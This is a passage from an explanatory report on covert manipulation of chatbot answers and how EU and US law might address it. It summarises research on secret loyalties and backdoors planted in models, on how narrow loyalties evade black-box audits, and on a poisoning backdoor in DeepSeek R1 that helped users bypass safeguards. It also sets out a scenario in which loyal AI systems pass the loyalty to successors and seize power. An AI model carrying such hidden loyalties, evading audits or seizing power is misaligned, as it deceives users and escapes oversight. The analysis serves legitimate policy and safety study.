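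Answers that draw on the web also change when the web does. If a newspaper publishes an investigation into rents in August, September's answers should be different. The group could save the cited pages with each answer to see whether the sources had changed or only the wording. But if the chatbot began citing a landlords' association instead of the city's housing office, the group couldn't tell whether the association had improved its website or the operator had changed how the chatbot ranks sources.

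AI companies could make manipulation easier to notice by announcing every update. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), they make many updates without announcing them, so a model can change while its name stays the same.

### Is slant the easiest tampering to catch?

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, rank the ways an attacker could make a model serve the attacker's interests. They consider systematic ideological bias the least concerning, below hidden triggers and secret loyalties, because it appears consistently and evaluators can find it just by repeatedly asking a model about sensitive subjects. They think the main thing missing is an institution with the staff to do this. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) seems to contradict their claim that such bias is easy to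 find, as it calls subtle political bias "extremely difficult to detect".

The two claims are about different observers. Phan and colleagues mean that a user can rarely spot the bias in a single response. They found it themselves by comparing many responses, which is the method Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

The arithmetic supports Banerjee and Aarne when a slant is both broad and large. Testers could detect a model slanted against rent control in most of its replies from a few hundred answers. But Banerjee and Aarne concede that what counts as neutral is contested, that a government's verdict on bias can easily become political, and that post-training can suppress a bias on the surface while subtle patterns persist.

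A broad slant can still escape notice if it is small, but then it also does less harm. If the share of answers against rent control rises from 50% to 51%, one in a hundred people who ask gets a changed answer. In the earlier example of 10 million people, that is 100,000 people, and if 2% of them choose differently as a result, the slant changes 2,000 choices. An operator who wanted to influence more people would have to change more answers, making the slant easier to detect.

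A narrow change involves no such trade-off. The operator can slant every answer on one local ballot measure, and the model's general scores will hardly move. On the last section's evidence, people are also easiest to sway on such measures. The claim that slant is easy to detect therefore holds for a model that favours one party on every issue, but not for one that slants only its answers about rent control in one city. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that narrow hidden loyalties deliberately built into models were also hard to detect from outputs alone, while checks on the training data did better.

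### What insiders can see

Someone inside the company doesn't have to infer a change from thousands of answers.

| Question | Inside the company | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system prompt changed? | Staff with access can read each version, if the company keeps them | Only if the company publishes the prompt or the chatbot can be made to repeat it |
| Has the model changed? | Staff know when it changed and what they trained it on | Testers can sometimes tell that it changed, but not why |
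| Why did search choose these pages? | Staff can read the ranking rules | Testers see only the pages the answer cites |
| What did real users read? | Staff can analyse real conversations | Testers can recruit volunteers, or guess what people ask |

Access to a model's weights and training data makes a large difference to whether auditors notice manipulation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors can also only ask questions, although EU rules will soon give approved researchers some access to ChatGPT's data.

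OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) shows that a company can check real conversations for political bias. OpenAI wrote about 500 test questions on 100 topics and had one of its models grade the answers for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting an opinion as the model's own. It then applied the same grading to a sample of ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

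No outsider could produce or check OpenAI's 0.01% figure for biased answers. It is also less reassuring than it sounds. ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day, and 0.01% of each billion is 100,000. Most prompts aren't political, so the biased share of political answers must be higher. If one prompt in a hundred were political, that share could be as high as 1%. OpenAI also chose the definition of bias and left out answers that rely on web search, which matter most for a local race.

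Insiders can expose a change only if they look for it and are willing to report it. If the company's leaders ordered the change, the employees who knew most about it would have the most to lose by speaking up. Even an honest company can miss a problem it has no test for, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Users caught that problem because the replies were often absurd enough to post online, but a voter who read a slanted answer about a ballot measure would have no reason to post it.

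## Is this a distinct systemic risk?

A risk is systemic when its harm spreads through a whole society or market because many people depend on the same thing. In banking, the usual example, one reckless bank can lose its own customers' money, but banks that have all made the same bad loans fail together. Misleading one voter, or a thousand voters in unrelated ways, is harmful but not a systemic risk.

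Chatbots could create this kind of dependence. Suppose a million people vote on a rent-control measure, and 100,000 of them misunderstand it and vote against their own preference. If they misunderstand it for unrelated reasons, about half will err in each direction, and one side will get only a few hundred more mistaken votes than the other. If a chatbot gives all 100,000 the same false account, every mistaken vote helps the same side.

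Even if deliberate manipulation of AI answers is a systemic risk, it is a distinct one only if existing measures against related risks, such as jailbreaks, social media propaganda and highly persuasive AI, would miss it.

### Two legal definitions

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk for general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on its model. Sadeddine and colleagues note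 that the Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Manipulating a popular model's answers easily meets the definition's conditions on impact and spread, but it fits the condition on capabilities poorly. Even an old model could tell people that sunscreen causes cancer if one line were added to its system prompt. Although only the most capable models attract hundreds of millions of users, their danger here comes from their popularity, which the definition treats separately from capabilities.

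The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in full in *AI Act Documents*, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

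Much of this describes a shifted answer, and the code gives particular weight to cases where people can't reasonably detect the influence. But it also emphasises long conversations and a model's ability to persuade and deceive, and a false claim about sunscreen can mislead people without either. The code lists six characteristics that help make a risk systemic, and shifted answers have some of them.

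| Characteristic in the code | Do shifted answers have it? |
|---|---|
| The risk grows with the model's capabilities | Weakly; people may trust a better model more |
| It grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| It can happen quickly | Yes for a system prompt, no for pretraining |
| It can trigger other risks | Possibly, for example if false health advice lowers vaccination rates |
| It is hard to reverse | The operator can delete a line in minutes, but nobody can easily rerun an election |
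| A few people can cause disproportionate harm | Yes; one employee changed Grok's replies for everyone |

The last row also applies to some outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting text in public code repositories. This took very few resources. The backdoor helped users bypass the model's safeguards, so it didn't change anyone else's answers.

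Developers tend to treat manipulation as something a capable model does in conversation. Google DeepMind (2026) tracks whether someone could misuse a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, measures how far models shift opinions through dialogue, including those of other models, and describes a mitigation that reduced the shifts by as much as 62%. An unpersuasive model that gives everyone the same falsehood about sunscreen could appear safe on tests like these, which is a good practical reason to treat shifted answers as a distinct risk. The code lets companies assess other risks, and its examples include false content, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. But a company would have to choose to count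 its own control over the answers as a threat.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* instead lists four categories of systemic risk: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and effects on public health, minors, wellbeing and gender-based violence. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* points out that the law never gives a general definition of the term. Companies must consider how the design and deliberate manipulation of their service contribute to these risks, how many people could be affected, and how hard the damage would be to undo. They must also consider differences between languages, which matters for cases like the Russian-language answers in Latvia.

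None of this depends on advanced capabilities. The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population, and ChatGPT has been among them since August 2026. If someone slanted ChatGPT's answers about a national election, the harm would almost certainly fall within the law's categories.

But the categories are so loose that placing a risk in one of them does little to show how serious it is. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes them as broad and ambiguous enough to cover a very wide range of policy issues, and finds strong agreement only that disinformation is one of the main risks. Regulators may also overlook a risk that nobody has yet seen. The law covers foreseeable harm, yet *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first official EU report on systemic risks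 for including only those that had already materialised. Such a report would omit a well-hidden change to an AI system's answers.

### Do the mistakes cancel?

Researchers call the dependence of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is better than every available alternative. This is because everyone then makes the same errors.

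Different companies' models also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. If k forecasters make unbiased errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two is r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

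k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula gives about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.2 for the three models, so consulting a second and third chatbot adds very little.

This probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measured an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models are more correlated with one another than with the truth, especially larger models and those from the same company.

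These are accidental errors, which models may share because they learned from much the same text. A deliberate change by one operator would affect only its own chatbot and the products built on the same model. The more alike chatbots normally are, the more a single altered one should stand out when someone compares them.

Comparing chatbots works less well when a change reaches several of them at once. Germain's hot-dog claim and the more favourable Chinese-language answers about China's leaders both appeared in more than one company's products. Outsiders who influence the sources that all the companies use can therefore cause the shared errors that monoculture theory describes. An operator can cause them only among its own users, but a popular chatbot has enough users for that to matter.

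The theory has critics, including one of its founders. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden argue that monoculture is less harmful than many people suppose. They mainly discuss hiring, and argue that the same number of people end up without jobs whether firms share an algorithm or each use their own, because the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. This is their reply to the common fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, someone whom it ranks low will never find work.

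This reply doesn't apply to chatbots. Jobs are limited, so rejecting one applicant gives another a chance, but giving one tenant a false answer doesn't make anyone else more likely to get a true one. They also argue that bias is easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the interaction of many, and this argument does apply to chatbots. It helps an honest company with access to its own system, but it helps outsiders less.

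Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture loses information, because different algorithms can correct one another. They show that a single system combining them all could recover that information, but they doubt whether this is practical. A tenant who asks several chatbots is doing something similar by hand, though Spiro's figures suggest that this has limits.

How long a shared mistake lasts depends on the feedback it produces. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studies a freight market in which language models choose for the shippers. The models agreed strongly at first, but whether the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. If a chatbot sends everyone to one restaurant, some of them will soon see the queue and go elsewhere. Voters misled about a ballot measure get no comparable feedback before they vote, and someone who gives up sunscreen may not see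 the consequences for decades.

### One answer, and nothing to check it against

A chatbot's single reply hides disagreements that a page of links would show, and *AI as Part of Self* (2026) warns that users may feel they understand a subject while losing the means to check what they have read. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) extends the concern to which subjects an answer brings up. Since the 1970s, research has found that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, and a few chatbots could similarly influence a large part of the public.

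According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), users may find it nearly impossible to recognise that their source is corrupt, because AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can give away an unreliable human expert. This is too strong as a general claim, since AI systems sometimes do express doubt. Claude, for example, warned that it had found only Russian state media reporting the capture of Volnoye. The worry applies better to planted falsehoods, which a chatbot may state as confidently as anything else.

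A tenant who doubts a chatbot's answer about rent control might ask it whether it is sure. This can catch random mistakes, since a chatbot's answers vary. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that asking may also expose a falsehood planted in the system prompt, but probably not one trained into the model. Switching to another product might not help if it runs on the same model, and users often can't tell whether it does.

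### Newspapers, television and search engines

People have long worried about private control of public information. The best evidence that a media company can change votes comes from television. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with similar towns whose companies hadn't. They estimated in 2007 that the channel had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it.

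Search engines are a closer comparison, because their users are also looking for answers. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that ranked web pages to favour one candidate, the other or neither. Biased rankings raised the number of people willing to vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 people in 100 to 60. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no sign of noticing it.

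Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017, in a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and found an increase of 39%. Warnings about the bias reduced the increase to 22%, and more detailed warnings reduced it to 14%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect.

A 2021 study led by Tim Draws suggests a different explanation for these results. Participants saw equal numbers of pages for and against a position, and only the order differed. The order had no detectable effect on how much their attitudes changed. Exploratory analysis suggested that people adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they read. This would make chatbots more of a concern, because a chatbot decides what its users read as well as the order.

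These experiments support both sides of the argument. They show that hidden influence over information is older than chatbots and can have a large effect in a laboratory. But search engines have had this power for more than two decades, and nobody has shown that a search company used it to swing an election. Perhaps the companies had too much to lose, though such manipulation would also have been hard to prove.

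Because a chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, a slant limited to one district may leave no public copy. A newspaper's readers all get much the same edition, which a rival editor can buy and complain about. Personalised search results may also leave no public copy, but they show the reader several publishers at once.

Chatbots may also weaken the sources that could show their answers are wrong. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that publishers could lose the income or motivation to keep writing if readers stop visiting their sites. If local newspapers close, a tenant will have fewer ways to check an answer about a council race, and chatbots will have less reliable material to draw on. This could happen without manipulation, but it would make manipulation easier.

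### Why people may not switch

Users who distrust a chatbot can switch to another in seconds, often for free. Many already use more than one. Pew's figures for the three most popular chatbots imply that the average US user has tried at least 1.7 of them. In this respect, people depend less on any one chatbot than they once did on the only newspaper in town.

But people need a reason to switch chatbots. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes between loyalties that a company admits to, which market pressure and public scrutiny might control, and secret ones, which are designed to escape both. Competition should restrain a company that announces a slant, as xAI has with Grok, better than one that hides it. People who use several chatbots may notice a discrepancy by chance, but only if they ask each one about the same subject.

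In a 2025 essay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, the best-known sceptics about AI and elections, argued that fears about generative AI go beyond the evidence, largely because mass persuasion is hard. Most people pay little attention to political messages, and information is only one influence on how they vote.

This is a strong argument against panic over AI-written propaganda, which has to compete for attention with everything else online. It applies less well to someone who has asked a chatbot a question and wants the answer. Simon and Altay's point about votes still holds, and it is consistent with the modest effects in the experiments described earlier.

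### Real, systemic or catastrophic?

The risk is real if someone can shift answers, someone has a reason to, and the answers affect people. There is good evidence for all three. An employee changed what Grok told the public in May 2025, the unknown owners of the Kalamazoo Beacon got a candidate's message into ChatGPT, and people in experiments moved towards slants in AI answers that they hadn't been told about. Researchers have yet to show that a hidden slant changed a vote or a medical decision.

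For the risk to be systemic, one change must also reach a large share of the people facing a decision before anyone corrects it. A fake local news site is unlikely to achieve this on its own. The operator of a leading chatbot could, but its reach depends on the subject. Few US adults told Pew that they consulted chatbots about the 2026 elections, and those who did were spread over several products, so in most races a change to one chatbot would reach too few voters to matter. The risk is more likely to be systemic in health, because far more adults get medical advice from chatbots, and bad advice can injure people without reaching a majority.

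Regulators call a bank systemically important because of the damage its failure would cause, even if it has never come close to failing. By that standard, the largest chatbots already carry a systemic risk, at least for health. The claim is weaker as a description of past harm, because nobody has documented a case on that scale.

Arguments that the risk could be catastrophic usually depend on the actions AI systems take, and much less on the answers they give. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, leaving nobody to refuse an order. Developers could build in secret loyalties that appear only after the systems are in use. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic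 planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. Only the part about persuasion directly involves the answers AI systems give the public.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the organisation that published Davidson's paper, sets out one path in more detail. An AI system with a secret loyalty does most of the work of developing its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. Eventually all of the company's systems share the loyalty and seize power. Forethought, which describes the note as rough, estimates that such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. This path does not require the public to believe any false answers.

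This supports Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of ideological slant as the least worrying form of tampering, though based on severity rather than ease of detection. A model that works against its users across many tasks could do far more damage than one that misleads them about rent control.

AI answers could do more gradual damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains how the slow loss of shared knowledge could make societies unable to govern themselves, and suggests that this might become catastrophic. But the subtler danger it describes comes from pressures that nobody directs, such as personalised content that leaves people with different pictures of reality. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that if most people rely on AI agents with overlapping training data, they may start to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. These arguments would hold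 even if nobody deliberately manipulated the answers.

Control over AI answers could still help people already trying to seize power, for instance by keeping the public calm or confused for a few days. Coup plotters have long tried to take over broadcasters for this reason. In July 2016, soldiers attempting a coup in Turkey occupied the state broadcaster and forced a newsreader to read out their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people into the streets, and the coup failed. Plotters who controlled one chatbot would also face competing sources of information, unless most people had come to rely on that chatbot alone.

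## Which laws reach shifted answers, and what do their critics say?

Regulators in the European Union (EU) and the United States are trying to apply laws mostly written for other purposes to chatbots. The EU requires very large online services to look for and reduce harms they could do to society. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed treating the secret steering of AI answers as deceiving customers.

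One hypothetical case is enough to test both approaches. A month before a city votes on rent control, the owner of a popular chatbot has an engineer add a line to its system prompt. From then on, every answer on the subject begins by claiming that rent control makes housing scarcer, and nobody outside the company knows why.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already had the label. A service qualifies at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. PPC Land (2026) points out that the companies supply these figures themselves.

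The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", so a written reply could count as a result. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service", which answers questions partly by searching the web.

The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT an online platform, like a social network. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that OpenAI might have welcomed this label. It would have implied that ChatGPT's replies are somebody else's content, and platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users post.

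The designation brings five main duties, and they differ in how likely they are to expose the owner's line.

| Duty | What the company must do | Would it expose the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify and analyse systemic risks from the service's design, functioning and use, including before it launches features likely to affect those risks critically | Only if the people writing the assessment know about the line and report it |
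| Mitigation | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified | No, if the assessment leaves the line out |
| Audit | Undergo an independent audit every year | Perhaps, if the auditors ask for old versions of the prompt, though possibly months after the vote |
| Researcher access | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, and let other researchers use data that is publicly accessible on the service | Perhaps, if somebody asks for the right data |
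| Advertising archive | Publish each advertisement with its advertiser, targeting and reach, and keep it for a year after it last ran | No, because the line isn't an advertisement |

OpenAI must comply "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, though some news reports gave earlier dates. After that deadline, the Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global annual revenue for breaches.

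None of these duties forbids the owner's line outright. They mostly rely on the company to describe its own risks, and an owner who has hidden an instruction from the public will probably keep it out of the risk assessment too. The DSA does require companies to consider intentional manipulation of their service, but its examples are inauthentic use and automated exploitation, which outsiders do. The DSA therefore suits fake local news sites such as the Kalamazoo Beacon better, since OpenAI has no reason to protect the people who run them.

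The Commission's power to investigate is a bigger threat to the owner. It can demand internal data about a service and "any related system", so an employee's tip could expose the line. But enforcement is slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the shopping site Temu in October 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. The DSA allows interim measures in urgent cases, but somebody would have to find the line before the vote.

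Researchers have had mixed results in getting access to data. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for access by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the same rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

### Replies written without a web search

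It is not settled whether the designation covers replies that ChatGPT writes without searching. In Stan's example, the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when they discuss with it whom to vote for. The 159.1 million figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine call a slice of its users in the EU.

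A cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave a gap, according to *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a good case for covering both. The Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision, and the company must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. Joan Barata, a legal scholar, was more doubtful before the designation. He told Tech Policy Press that only some features of ChatGPT are search in the strict sense, and that the law would need to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* raises a more basic doubt,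 because the DSA applies only to intermediary services, which normally means companies that pass on or host other people's information.

The owner's line may be easier to reach than this dispute suggests. It changes replies with and without a search, so the Commission could examine its effect on search alone. A well-advised owner might then add an instruction to answer housing questions without searching, and the Commission would first have to win the argument about related systems.

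Other chatbots fall under different rules or outside the strict tier. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) cites a Commission source as saying that the EU would treat a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is, differently. The Commission already supervises X as a very large platform, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. A standalone chatbot with 40 million EU users would face none of the five duties, even if its owner made the same change.

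### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some practices outright. One ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To break it, the owner's line would have to do all of the following:

- materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
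- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The line is arguably a deceptive technique, since the owner hid it and meant it to sway voters. The other conditions are harder to prove. Many economists would defend the sentence about scarcer housing, and no experiment on hidden slants has measured votes. A regulator would also have to argue that voting differently on rent control is a significant harm to the voter. The case would be much stronger if the line exaggerated the dangers of sunscreen, because skin cancer is plainly a significant harm.

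The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings stricter duties that do not apply yet. But a system's "intended purpose" is the one its provider gives in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and a provider is unlikely to state there that it wants to influence votes.

A third part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, in the Act's narrower sense of the term, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

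These duties apply to the model, but the system prompt is part of the product built around it. The owner could therefore use it to change every answer about rent control, and the model's documentation would probably still be accurate. The security duty should help against a stranger, and perhaps against a rogue employee, but it does little against the person who runs the company. The training summary is more useful when someone slants the pretraining data, though it describes the sources only in broad terms.

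### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, after President Trump ordered the agency in December 2025 to write one. Unlike a law, a policy statement only tells companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law, in this case Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has long prohibited unfair or deceptive business practices.

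The FTC reasons in four steps, which Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out in detail:

1. AI companies have promised, in their marketing and by selling chatbots as tools for solving problems, to give the best answers that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers reasonably expect accuracy as a result, and they rely on it. The FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.
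3. A company breaks that expectation if it deliberately steers answers towards a goal that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect, whatever its motive. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct supposed "historical injustices".
4. If the company hasn't told users, it is probably deceiving them. In law, the FTC must still show that the misleading impression was material and likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out in its objections.

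The FTC doesn't count hallucinations, false statements caused by a model's technical limits, as deception. Mondaq's *Truth Isn’t A Factory Setting* says the FTC also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the US Constitution doesn't protect.

A company can also steer its answers legally if it tells users, but the FTC sets a fairly high bar for disclosure, as Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. A notice "buried in terms of service", or a single notice that later advertising obscures, may not be enough if people still think the system aims for the most accurate answer. Businesses that adapt or deploy someone else's model could also be liable, according to the same account.

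The FTC's theory fits shifted answers better than either EU law does. It covers deliberate changes that users don't know about and wouldn't expect, and it doesn't require proof that anyone changed a vote. It would cover the February 2025 instruction that made Grok ignore pages accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

The FTC describes steering as deliberately producing "a worse output in service of another objective". The owner could argue in defence that the line about housing improved the answer, and bring economists to support this. The FTC would then have to decide what counts as an accurate answer about rent control.

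Even if the FTC won, a first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys. The FTC also hasn't adopted the theory yet. Public comments on its proposal closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the agency has neither finalised it nor said when it might.

### Objections to the proposal

CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* describes opposition from across the political spectrum. Several critics dispute the idea that a model is accurate by default and becomes less so when a company changes it. *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* argues that before a developer makes any choices, a model only reflects patterns in its training text, including the contradictions. Whatever accuracy it has comes from deliberate training, which is itself a form of "steering".

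This objection is right about how models work, but it weakens the FTC's case less than it seems to. A court doesn't need a neutral model to find that an owner told the public one thing and instructed the chatbot to do another. The objection matters more when the FTC has to say which of two deliberate choices made the answer worse.

PYMNTS questions how the FTC would prove deliberate steering. A chatbot's answers vary even without it, and the FTC hasn't explained how it would tell steering from honest error. The agency could, however, demand a company's internal records, and a dated line in a system prompt would be good evidence of intent. Intent would be much harder to prove if the slant came from thousands of training examples.

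Other critics think the FTC is going beyond its powers. Sayyed (2026), a former head of policy planning at the agency, accepts that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and that the concern is genuine, but argues that the proposal departs from the FTC's established approach. The agency's earlier AI cases mostly concerned specific claims that it could check, unlike an answer about rent control, which has no accuracy rate to measure. For example, Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, and the FTC said that a test had found 53%.

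The most widely shared objection is about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". In their joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) also warn of jawboning, in which officials informally pressure private companies to change what they publish. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, takes the more qualified view that the Constitution protects only some AI output.

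Some of the same criticism comes from groups that usually oppose regulation. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, cites a 1973 Supreme Court case about newspaper job advertisements, whose outcome depended on the difference between commercial and other speech. The FTC can require advertisements for a chatbot to be truthful, but this difference makes it harder to apply the same rule to the chatbot's answer about a ballot measure, which isn't selling anything.

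The FTC's proposal also targets state law, singling out Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent AI systems from disadvantaging protected groups. The FTC argues that such a law can pressure companies into altering their systems' answers, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about state laws like this, which it thinks raise free speech problems, but it also wants the FTC to show restraint about its own authority. The ACLU objects to the proposal's effect on state anti-discrimination law.

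Only one of these comments deals mainly with people outside the companies. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argues that the FTC considers what AI companies do on purpose but overlooks manipulation from outside. The Pravda network, for instance, makes no promises to ChatGPT's customers, and OpenAI isn't steering ChatGPT's answers when it fails to filter the network out. Other US rules cover some outsiders. Since October 2024 the FTC has banned fake reviews, so a marketing firm that praises a sunscreen under an invented customer's name is already breaking the law. That ban doesn't cover an anonymous political site that poses as a newspaper.

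### Political pressure on answers

The FTC's proposal follows a year of pressure on AI companies from Republican officials. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that distorts AI output. The order doesn't cover the chatbots the public uses, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it easier to train one model for everyone than a separate one for the government.

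In the same month Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He cited a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, and one refused to answer. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records on whether they suppressed information to produce curated answers.

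The records might have revealed something useful, but the demand for them was based on an unflattering opinion, given in reply to a question that has no factual answer. The obvious way for a company to avoid another letter was to make its chatbot rank Trump higher or refuse to rank presidents at all.

The FTC proposal could have a similar effect without anyone sending a letter. If the agency finalises it, a company's lawyers reviewing its chatbot's answers on climate change, vaccines and policing can't be sure which ones the FTC would call distorted, but they can guess. The easiest protection is to soften the answers that the administration dislikes. Tech Policy Press objects that the agency repeatedly portrays AI companies as planning to indoctrinate users with progressive ideas. The agency's independence is also in doubt, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

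The softened answers would meet all three conditions for shifted answers. They would also be deceptive by the FTC's own reasoning, because the agency says pressure from a state law is no excuse, and pressure from a federal agency seems no better an excuse. A later FTC under a Democratic president could use the same theory to push answers the other way.

A regulator that decides what counts as accurate can itself shift answers. China's rules, which set pass marks for political answers, are the extreme version. In the EU's milder version, the Commission judges whether a company has done enough about risks to elections and civic discourse, and to do that it sometimes has to take a view on which claims are false. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) compare EU and US approaches to accuracy and argue that both could worsen misplaced trust, subtle manipulation, and the narrowing of views as everyone gets similar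 answers. They recommend rules that do more than demand greater factual precision.

### What a disclosure rule can and can't do

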